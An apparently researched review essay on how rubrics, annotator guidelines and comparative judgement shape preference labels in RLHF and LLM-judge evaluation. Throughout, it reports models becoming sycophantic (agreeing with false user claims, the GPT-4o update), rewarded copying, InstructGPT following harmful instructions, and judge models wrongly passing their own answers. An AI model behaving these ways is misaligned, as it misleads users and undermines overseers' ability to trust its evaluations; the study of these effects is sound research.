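Teachers have marked essays by criteria for decades. Exam researchers also study comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review is a standard reference for the finding that teachers mark more reliably with a rubric. *A review of rubric use in higher education* similarly reports that rubrics can lead markers to relatively similar interpretations of students' work, but that validity needs more attention.

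The case for comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in the 1920s that people are better at telling two things apart than at giving each an absolute value. Comparison also cancels out differences in how strict judges are, as it does with leniency in job appraisals. Pollitt, a leading advocate, argued in 2012 that comparative judgement is both more valid and more reliable than marking by criteria. Later researchers found his claim about reliability too optimistic for the number of comparisons usually collected. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues pooled 49 assessments and found that reliability was generally high but varied widely, depending partly on the number of comparisons.

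That reliability applies to the pooled scale, not to any single choice. In *JudgmentBench*, the 0.908 likewise applies to the pooled scale and the 66.9% to single choices. But pooling does not remove a shared preference for length or agreement.

Judges' comments suggest that they consider sensible criteria when they compare. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) reports that, in earlier studies, judges collectively considered the full range of relevant qualities, though individuals differed and no single decision covered them all. This supports the argument that people can reward qualities nobody listed. But judges may omit reasons they know to be improper from their comments, or not know what influenced them.

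A 2009 experiment by Bramley avoided that problem by preparing pairs of chemistry scripts that differed in only one feature. Poor written English had little effect. Scripts with blank answers ranked the equivalent of about two marks lower on average than scripts with wrong answers in the same places, though the difference was not statistically significant. Under a mark scheme, a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero. If the effect is real, the judges gave some credit for writing anything at all, much as annotators might for a padded answer.

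Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, question the assumption that comparison is valid because it combines the views of experts. One of their concerns is that non-experts, such as school pupils, sometimes produce rankings similar to those of experts. The rankings alone don't show whether pupils recognise good work or both groups respond to something superficial.

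In language assessment, the two methods often produce similar results, with correlations of around 0.85 or 0.9. *JudgmentBench* may have found such a large difference because one model wrote all its answers, which probably varied less than a class of students' work. RLHF projects also often compare answers from a single model, so the legal result may be more relevant to them than the results from language assessment.

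### When to score and when to choose

Scoring is most useful for a fault that an annotator can recognise in one answer without seeing the other, such as accepting a false premise. It also leaves a record, so a developer can find out if an annotator misses half the false premises and retrain that annotator. A long series of A and B choices would show only a vague tendency. The guide to rubrics from HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency that advises on higher education, similarly recommends separate criteria for identifying an individual student's strengths and needs. It notes that a single overall judgement is thought to be cheaper when only results for the whole population matter.

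Adding up the scores is harder to justify because points for other qualities can outweigh a serious fault, as with the charming but false answer in the earlier example. A developer who cares about sycophancy should compare the answers on that first, and use the totals only if it doesn't settle the choice.

An overall choice suits differences of degree, such as which of two accurate answers explains the reason better, and qualities that are hard to list in advance. Guidance still matters, because the summary ratings suggest that people fall back on general taste when they have no clear standard. In practice the two methods overlap. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes judges who had to make one overall choice between exam scripts but mostly worked question by question, with the mark scheme's requirements in mind.

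*JudgmentBench* proposes combining the methods by using the rubric to guide a comparison instead of to assign scores, but does not test this. A test would only require adding to its design a third group of lawyers, who would read the rubric before choosing, and some pairs of equally long answers. *ReportLogic* used a similar arrangement but measured only agreement.

Until someone runs that test, a developer could collect guided choices for every pair and have annotators score both answers in a random tenth of the pairs. At the lawyers' median speeds, this would raise the average time per pair from 1.9 minutes to about 2.9. The scores would show which faults annotators noticed, and the developer could check whether annotators had chosen the faulty answer anyway.

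## Guidelines and priority rules in RLHF projects

Developers write guidelines to train a model, so they rarely keep some annotators on the old version for comparison. A new guideline usually arrives with new staff, more annotator training and different answers to judge, any of which could explain a change in the labels. Project reports are therefore closer to case histories than to tests, but they often describe how the model behaved after training on the labels, which most of the experiments leave out. Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote the InstructGPT guideline, called for more study of how instructions affect labels.

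### From loose to close supervision

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from Scale AI, a labelling company, picked the best of four summaries. OpenAI explained the task through written instructions and about 100 sample comparisons that the researchers had labelled. The labels went into training almost immediately, so by the time Scale spotted a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

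The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Copying made its summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on reference summaries.

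However, accuracy does not fully explain the annotators' choices. They preferred the model's summary to the human-written reference for 96% of posts and 84% of articles, and preferred the source's first three sentences to the reference for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked for copied text because it was a quick way to check accuracy. If so, a guideline against inaccuracy led them to reward copying, a fault it did not mention.

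OpenAI supervised annotators much more closely in its next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It collected labels in batches, gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The table compares agreement in these projects and two later ones. The last column applies the kappa formula, assuming that people guessing would choose each option equally often.

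| Project | Whose choices | Options | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries of posts, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI summaries of posts, 2019 | Researchers and annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers and annotators | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
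| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened annotators with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened annotators with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Researchers and annotators | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |

The raw agreement rates overstate the improvement between 2019 and 2020, because random guesses match more often with two options than with four. Corrected for chance, agreement among researchers was about the same in both projects, but agreement between researchers and annotators roughly doubled. Closer supervision is a plausible cause. But OpenAI also changed how it recruited annotators and collected labels, and showed them two summaries at a time instead of four, so the written instructions may explain only part of the improvement.

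Screening doesn't seem to explain the high agreement in the InstructGPT project. The screened annotators had passed tests of how well they recognised sensitive content and matched the researchers' rankings. A second group from the same suppliers took no such tests but agreed with one another slightly more often. Screening could still be useful, because OpenAI wanted annotators who would notice harmful content, and agreement doesn't measure that.

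*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares labels from highly educated in-house annotators, who had been through several rounds of training, with labels from members of the public. On 209 pairs of answers, the two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time, or on about nine pairs. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other did not. The comparison gives some idea of what annotation training changes, but the groups also differed in education, and the prompts covered subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, where flattery is hardly an issue.

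### The case for saying little

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It asked annotators to choose the more helpful and honest answer and left them to interpret those words. The paper's general argument for human feedback helps to explain this choice. Anthropic expected such feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. If that is right, a detailed rubric could replace the judgements the developer wants to collect.

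Anthropic also judged annotators mainly on the variety and sophistication of their conversations with the model, rather than on their agreement with others about which answers were best. Its researchers agreed with the annotators' choices only about 63% of the time. Such low agreement is expected in a descriptive task and isn't evidence that the labels were bad, but it makes it harder to interpret patterns in them, such as the preference, discussed earlier, for answers that agree with the user.

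Anthropic's instructions did contain one firm rule, which told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. Anthropic presumes in the paper that this rule is why its models became somewhat more honest. The guess is reasonable, but nobody labelled the same conversations without the rule, and annotators might well have marked down obvious lies anyway.

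### Faults that a guideline misses or creates

Light instructions worked less well for OpenAI when it collected safety data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. The instructions were underspecified, and some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

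Those annotators had a sensible idea of a good answer for users in their own country. Adding more annotators from that country might have strengthened the agreement on the hotline. A short rule such as "prefer an answer that asks where the user is or gives help available anywhere" would probably have corrected this. Unlike a false premise about physics, the fault is easy to see once someone points it out. It is harder for the guideline writer to anticipate it before collecting the labels, and correcting it later means relabelling or collecting new data.

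A rule can also lead to too much of the behaviour it rewards. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a plain answer was available. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Annotators may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned the same preference.

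If that suspicion is right, the instruction changed people's choices but also caused them to overcorrect. Admitting uncertainty improves a response only when the answer is uncertain. An example in which the confident answer wins because the facts are clear might have limited the overcorrection. Ouyang and colleagues did not test their explanation, and other parts of the training could also have encouraged hedging.

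InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this tendency to a different cause, a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data. If they are right, a better rule about false premises would have done little on its own, because annotators would rarely have needed it. They thought that deliberately collecting difficult prompts could greatly reduce both this problem and the hedging.

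Some criteria are too vague to apply. Early in the project, OpenAI asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but annotators had to speculate too much about how somebody might use the text. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. These are easier to answer from the text alone, although they miss harm that depends on who is reading. The question "Is this answer sycophantic?" may need similar treatment, because an annotator can more easily say whether the answer endorses a user's false claim or praises work without giving a reason.

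### Which criterion comes first

The InstructGPT project put helpfulness first for its training labels but reversed the order for its final evaluations, where the guideline stated that for most tasks, "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation rule reflected what they cared about. Using that rule in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request, and they worried that the model might start refusing innocent ones.

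In a hypothetical example, a student asks for three books on the history of canals. Answer A lists three, with a useful sentence about each, but one does not exist. Answer B lists two real books, with a note that the model couldn't find a third. An annotator looks up all the titles and scores both answers out of 7.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6 | 4 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 7 |
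| *Choice if helpfulness comes first* | ✓ | |
| *Choice if truthfulness comes first* | | ✓ |

The annotator's opinion of each answer is the same under both rules, but the label reverses. Suppose annotators follow whichever rule they are given in 80% of conflicts like this one. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score A higher than the other answer by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, under the first rule and lower by the same amount under the second.

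Ordinary quality checks could easily miss such a reversal. If the two criteria conflict in only 5% of pairs, two groups of annotators who each followed a different rule perfectly would still give the same label 95% of the time. This may be why the mismatch did little visible harm to InstructGPT. In the final evaluations, annotators preferred the largest model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, although the training labels followed the opposite rule. The model also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%) in tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text.

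The results for harmful requests look more like an effect of a rule that put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. The rule probably contributed, but any training that teaches a model to follow instructions might have had a similar effect, and OpenAI did not train a second model on labels that put harmlessness first for comparison.

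### Ways to avoid a conflict

The annotator in the canal example might object that an invented book isn't helpful, because the student could waste an afternoon looking for it. Under Anthropic's instruction, lying likewise isn't helpful. Answer A's helpfulness might then fall from 6 to 3, and B would win under either rule. A definition of helpfulness can therefore resolve some conflicts that would otherwise need a priority rule. It may also be easier for annotators to accept, since they don't have to choose an answer they consider less helpful. Neither approach works if the annotator doesn't check whether the book exists.

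A developer can also collect separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and settle conflicts between them later. Anthropic partly did this by holding separate red-teaming conversations, in which annotators tried to provoke the model into misbehaving and then picked the more *harmful* answer. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large safety dataset, goes further by recording both preferences for the same answers. For a request with dangerous implications, an annotator can mark the detailed answer as more helpful and the cautious one as less harmful.

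Separate labels let the developer decide which criterion takes priority and change that decision without paying for new labels. OpenAI could not do that with a single ranking that put helpfulness first. However, annotators must make a second judgement on every pair, and the halo effect may still cause one judgement to influence the other. Someone who dislikes an answer because it is dangerous might find it hard to call it helpful. For sycophancy, a project could ask annotators which answer is more accurate and, separately, which is more pleasant. Annotators could then record that they prefer a warmer answer without letting that preference decide the final label.

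No rule removes all need for judgement. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the legal concept of discretion to describe the latitude annotators have when principles conflict or fail to settle a case. They warn that annotators may use this latitude arbitrarily, and that models trained on the resulting choices may develop their own way of weighing the principles.

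The InstructGPT evaluation rule leaves annotators a lot of discretion because it makes an exception for answers that are much more helpful but slightly less truthful in low-stakes tasks. To apply the exception to the canal books, annotators have to decide whether three recommendations are *much* better than two, whether one invented title is a *slight* untruth, and whether a school essay is low-stakes. Conscientious annotators could disagree on all three questions. A stricter rule would leave less room for disagreement but would sometimes force annotators to reject a very useful answer over a trivial slip.

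High agreement is much easier to reach if the developer leaves out the difficult conflicts. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) deliberately kept only pairs with an objectively better answer when they built *LLMBar*, a set of 419 pairs that tests whether language models can judge which answer follows an instruction. The losing answer often has some superficial attraction, such as a more engaging tone, but their experts agreed 94% of the time. This is good evidence that informed people can look past an attractive tone when the criterion is clear and one answer is objectively better. It does not suggest that a rubric would bring agreement anywhere near 94% on ordinary preference data, where many pairs have no objectively better answer.

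### Sixteen annotators and a long guideline

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* includes a guideline with most of the elements of a full rubric. Its 16 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI systems. The guideline describes four qualities and lists positive and negative signals for each:

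| Quality, in order of priority | A positive signal | A negative signal |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the request | Covers every part of the question | Answers a different, easier question |
| Usefulness | Concrete facts that a reader can verify | Padding, or hedging without substance |
| Completeness | Mentions important counter-evidence | Leaves out a whole part of the question |
| Coherence | Sections follow a clear logic | Sections contradict each other |

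It also sets the order of reading. Annotators first note what the query asks for. They then read both reports in full without comparing them, and go through them again side by side, one quality at a time. They choose only after this second reading, and must write down the main reason. The project expects this to take 10 to 15 minutes and flags any pair finished in under three. This should discourage the kind of shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues suspected, although a slow annotator can still rely on first impressions.

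The guideline lists length, formatting and the number of citations as possible sources of bias. It states that longer isn't automatically better and that padding should count against a report, while the completeness criterion gives credit for relevant detail. Annotators therefore have a reason to choose the longer report when its extra material is relevant, which a warning about length alone would not give them.

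Its priority rule is less clear. The project sets no fixed weights, so as to capture how people trade the four qualities off against one another, yet annotators should use the order in the table "as a tie-breaker" when the qualities favour different reports. An annotator could follow this guideline by choosing the better-aligned report every time, or by reaching an overall judgement first and consulting the order only if still undecided. If report 1 is slightly better aligned and report 2 is far more complete, the first approach leads to report 1 and the second probably leads to report 2.

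*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* also describes unusually thorough checks. New annotators label 20 practice pairs and have to match the researchers' agreed answers on at least 80%, then discuss the results with a lead annotator. This is close to the frame-of-reference training that works well for job appraisals. It is a rather imprecise entrance test, because someone who would match the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has about a 24% chance of passing, while someone at 85% has about a 17% chance of failing.

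During the project, 5% of each batch are pairs with known answers, and annotators who score below 80% on these "across a sliding window of 50 items" must stop and retrain. If three people judge each of the 5,651 pairs in the dataset, each annotator makes about 1,060 judgements, of which about 53 are checks. A window of 50 checks would take nearly the whole project to fill. A window of 50 judgements of any kind would contain only two or three checks, too few to tell a careless annotator from an unlucky one. The check pairs also come from the set used for practice, so annotators may remember some of the answers.

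Despite this care, agreement was only the 71.4% mentioned earlier, about the same as in the OpenAI projects. With three annotators per pair and no ties allowed, that means roughly 57% of verdicts were unanimous and 43% were split two to one. But the project deliberately made the task hard by removing reports with evident errors and keeping the two best for each query, so few pairs had an obvious winner. The guideline could still have improved judgement a great deal, but there is no way to tell without a group that judged the same reports under a shorter guideline.

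The guideline would also need more work before anyone used it against sycophancy, which it doesn't mention. Its four qualities don't include factual accuracy, presumably because the filtering had already removed the clearest errors. A report that accepted the user's mistaken premise could even seem well aligned with the request.

### A guideline and a search engine

*Skywork-Reward-V2* came closer to testing the value of guidance. Starting from the same reward model, it added preference data that people had checked under three sets of conditions, and measured the average score on tests of reward models.

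| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no added data | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The above, plus notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Language models wrote the notes and guidelines. The notes recorded the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from a good answer. Adding the notes raised the score by 0.7 points, and the full protocol raised it by another 2.1.

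The gain from the notes is hard to distinguish from chance. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and when the developers trained reward models on the three sets beforehand, the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from the full protocol is much larger, but the same annotators worked under all three conditions, so practice could have contributed to it if they used the full protocol last. The protocol also came with more detailed rules for each type of task, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

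Another result suggests that tools matter a great deal. When people relabelled verified pairs without AI tools, they matched the verified label on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. The objective pairs include questions of fact, mathematics and code, to which even a careful annotator may not know the answer. For fact-checking, the protocol requires annotators to use a search engine and forbids them to rely entirely on a language model for the final decision.

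In the pasta question, "accuracy before warmth" doesn't help annotators who don't know the physics, but with a search engine they can look it up in less than a minute. Skywork's annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents, so checking did not make labels prohibitively expensive.

The models that wrote the notes for each pair worked from existing data in which one answer had already been marked as better. If their input showed which one, they may have written criteria that favoured it, and an annotator who followed those criteria would then have confirmed the old label. Human annotators did edit and verify the notes for the most carefully checked data. In a sample of 500, people rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, a good score, though some guidelines could still be poor.

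The project also worked mostly on easier cases, since annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those for which they couldn't determine a preference. The developers acknowledge that their protocol makes labels more consistent but less flexible, and that it may miss minority preferences. The project's success is therefore better evidence about choosing correct answers than about resisting a pleasant tone. None of the reported gains measures sycophancy separately, so the average score could have risen without any change in a preference for agreement.

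### Labels from users

Models can be trained on users' opinions as well as annotators'. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

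Suppose a reward model trained on annotators' labels scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below an honest one, and a second model trained on users' ratings scores it 1 point above. If the developer adds the two scores, with a weight of *w* on the second, the flattering answer wins whenever *w* is greater than 0.4. This can happen even if the annotators' labels are excellent and their rubric worked as intended.

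The episode is therefore poor evidence against rubrics, because users who give a thumbs-up aren't following an annotator guideline. Most of them are also rating answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes the bias worse.

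## What happens when language models label by rubric

Language models now produce many preference labels, and a researcher can change their instructions by editing a prompt. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, sent 129,770 requests to five judge models under six versions of a rubric. This took about 24 hours, and the evaluation calls cost $237, about what *ReportLogic* paid its experts for eight comparisons. A model can also label the same pair under every version without remembering the others.

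A language model's response to a rubric's wording is weak evidence of how people would respond, because people can forget a guideline and they start with different biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared two people and five models on 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. People chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A rule against rewarding formatting would therefore have much more bias to correct in those four models than in the two people, who showed very little.

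### Six labelling prompts and the models they trained

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six labelling prompts by how well a model performed after training on the resulting labels. Llama-3.1-70B scored answers from 0 to 9 under each prompt. The researchers turned gaps between the scores into preference pairs and trained a smaller model on 30,000 of them using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. They averaged the trained model's results on five benchmarks, then repeated the experiment with a different labelling model, Qwen2.5-72B, and with a different set of user requests.

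| What the labelling prompt contained | Main test | Qwen as labeller | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no guidance | 43.5 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| Two answers, no guidance | 41.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Two answers, coarse guideline | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.3 |
| Two answers, explanation required | 41.8 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| Two answers, coarse guideline and explanation | 41.2 | 41.0 | 41.9 |
| Two answers, detailed questions and explanation | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.5 |

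The smaller model scored 34.0 before this training. (The averages are recalculated from the individual benchmark scores, because some of the printed ones do not match them.)

The coarse guideline was hardly a rubric. It only described bands of scores, such as 8–9 for an "exceptional response that excels in all aspects", and named no criteria. Adding it barely helped, changing the average by between −0.9 and +1.2 points depending on the set-up. Since the bands gave the labeller almost nothing to apply, that range roughly indicates how much these averages vary by chance.

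The detailed prompt lowered the average by 0.9 points in the main test and by 0.2 and 1.4 in the repeats. Only the 1.4-point drop exceeds the largest change from the score bands, and only slightly. Still, the detailed prompt came last all three times. He and colleagues conclude that simple prompts work better because they leave more to the labeller's own judgement.

The quality of the questions may be a better explanation. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each request, and the labeller based its score largely on the number of yeses. The small model's instructions stressed whether an answer gives the user exactly what they asked for. For the pasta question, it might well have written "Does the answer say how much cooking time to take off?", which the flattering answer passes and the correct one fails. The detailed prompt also dropped the score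 bands, so the two prompts differed in more than the questions.

Benchmark results are only indirect evidence of label quality. The prompt affects the labeling model's scores, which determine the answer pairs used to train another model, and the benchmark that tests the trained model may have its own biases. With detailed questions, results fell in all three set-ups on WildBench and ArenaHard, where GPT models judge the answers, but rose in all three on LiveBench, which checks answers against known solutions. The detailed questions may therefore have produced a model whose answers other language models rate lower, without making it less capable. None of the benchmarks measures sycophancy.

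In *AIR*, scoring one answer at a time beat scoring two together by 1.3 to 2.2 points, a larger difference than any change to the guidelines made. The model graders in *JudgmentBench* did better when choosing between answers than when scoring them, but the two-answer prompts in *AIR* required two scores rather than a choice.

### Clearer clauses and human judgement

Han and Kim looked for unclear parts of a rubric by finding where models disagreed. An editor model split each rubric into small criteria, and five judges from three companies applied them to practice items. The editor then rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, adding examples when the practice items included suitable ones. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria. The editor never saw human ratings, which the researchers used only to evaluate the result.

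On news summaries, the rewriting raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the control criteria made almost no difference. The correlation with expert ratings changed by only −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and ordinary dialogue, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts rose enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

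This controlled experiment shows the gap between agreement and validity. When a clause had two readings, the editor had to pick one, and nothing required it to pick the one the experts would have chosen. A developer who knows the right reading could clarify the clause and might do much better.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric significantly improved agreement between model graders and people, although the effect varied by subject and model. Model graders also matched people better on items where the people agreed with one another, so a rubric tested only on clear cases will look better than it is.

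Studies that give people and models the same rubric are useful for comparing graders, but they seldom vary the rubric. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how AI systems use financial tools, a model and pairs of people scored the quality of final answers. Weighted kappa was 0.567 between the people and 0.720 between the model and their average. This comparison favours the model, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model is more reliable than a person. If one person gives an answer 3 and the other gives it 5, a model that gives it 4 matches their average exactly, although it agrees with neither.

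*RubricBench* did vary the rubric. From the drop in human accuracy described earlier, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the quality of the rubric, not the judge's reasoning. That seems right for rubrics with the wrong criteria, but it does not show that people and models respond alike to a good rubric.

### Telling a judge to ignore length

Developers often add a warning about a bias to the judge's prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends telling judges to penalise unnecessary length. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) checked whether length still affected the verdicts when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared artificial job interviews under the instruction "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". Longer interviews did slightly worse overall, but interviews with longer individual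 turns did better, and the second effect was stronger.

The paper calls the instruction effective, but it does not report how the same judges behaved without it. Any remaining preference for long turns might also reflect better content. Hou and colleagues compared verdicts with and without a sentence about length bias, and nearly all stayed the same. The better-controlled evidence therefore suggests that a warning does very little, though those judges may have had little length bias to correct.

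The size and direction of the bias vary a lot between models. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table shows the percentage of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the percentage favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Lean towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points |
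| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points |

All five, including Claude, which leaned towards brevity, usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off. An instruction to penalise length might correct Llama's bias but worsen Claude's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar overcorrection in trained reward models, which can prefer short wrong answers to correct ones after efforts to remove length bias.

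Soumik also tried a general rubric, in which the judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving its verdict. He reports no significant gain in agreement with people from this rubric alone. The largest significant gain, 11.5 percentage points for Claude, came from combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders. When the two verdicts conflicted, the procedure recorded a tie, so part of the gain could come from calling ties more often.

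Tests of warnings about flattery are harder to find. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has suitable answer pairs, since it measures sycophancy among other biases and limits length differences between the answers. Running such pairs with and without a definition of sycophancy would take little effort. The closest evidence comes from a training experiment.

### When a rubric for courtesy rewards agreement

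In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric for one quality can affect sycophancy without mentioning it. They took 20 values that sound desirable or at least harmless, such as empathy, courtesy and mentorship, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. A second rubric for each value prioritized its opposite. During training, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them from 1 to 5 under one of these rubrics. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

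After 1,000 training steps, the researchers sent each model 3,328 test messages and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On average, models failed to do so 39.9% of the time when the rubrics emphasised the value, 36.9% when they suppressed it, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap of 2.95 points between emphasising and suppressing is modest, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The average gap was also still growing, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500.

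None of the rubrics used the word "sycophancy", but several described it. The courtesy rubric favored an answer that "never contradicts or embarrasses the user". The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Under either rubric, the flattering answer to the pasta question would probably score higher than the accurate one.

This partly reflects how the researchers chose the values. They screened 3,602 candidates for those most likely to make a judge favour agreement, so the result shows that the side effect can happen but not how common it is. In a control experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Emphasising context-awareness, whose rubric rewarded answers that fit "the user's evident worldview", increased inappropriate agreement. Emphasising data responsibility reduced it, and that rubric penalised validating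 false information to please the user. The direction seems to depend on what the rubric rewards, even when its title has nothing to do with agreement.

Guidelines for human annotators could have the same problem. A new criterion for warmth might weaken an entry on sycophancy if it tells annotators to penalise answers that make users feel wrong. The specimen rubric limits this risk by letting warmth decide only between equally accurate answers.

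The suppressed rubrics also give a rough idea of how much an instruction against sycophancy can achieve. One of them told the judge to penalise answers "that simply agree with whatever the user says", which is close to naming sycophancy. Together, the 20 suppressed rubrics lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral judge. That is far less than the online guess described earlier, but the guess included training on prompts likely to provoke sycophancy, and the prompts here were mostly ordinary requests. The small model may also have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the claims.

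Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy with another model grader, which matched the majority of three authors on 92% of 299 answers. The authors had discussed their disagreements first, so this is a generous test. When three different models applied the same grading instructions to existing preference data, any two gave the same label for inappropriate agreement on only 71% to 78% of answers. One flagged 42% of the answers and another 31%. The absolute rates therefore depend heavily on the grader, but comparing two rubrics with the same grader is more trustworthy.

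They also used the grader to re-examine human labels. In Anthropic's public preference data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. This gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim but only 3.4 points when the claim was an invalid moral or interpersonal one, which supports the earlier suspicion that some of the measured preference for agreement is justified. The pattern does not hold everywhere, since in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for answers, the gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points.

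### Objective criteria and a model's own answers

An objective criterion should leave very little room for the bias that a vague one may allow. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with criteria that a computer program can check. Some were simple instructions, such as using no commas, and others were tests of whether code works. Twelve models judged whether their own and other models' answers met each criterion.

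The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them. A judge that passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 20% of those in unrelated models' answers has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 models had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly different from 1. On the code tests, most ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

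That figure needs some care because it is a ratio of fairly rare mistakes. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly. To check whether its failures were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how often the judges as a whole misjudged them. The ratio stayed well above 1 in every group except the easiest. This does not rule out a shared misunderstanding, since a model that misreads a programming problem may write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason.

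On the simple instructions, self-preference was significantly worse when models chose between two answers than when they checked criteria one by one. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

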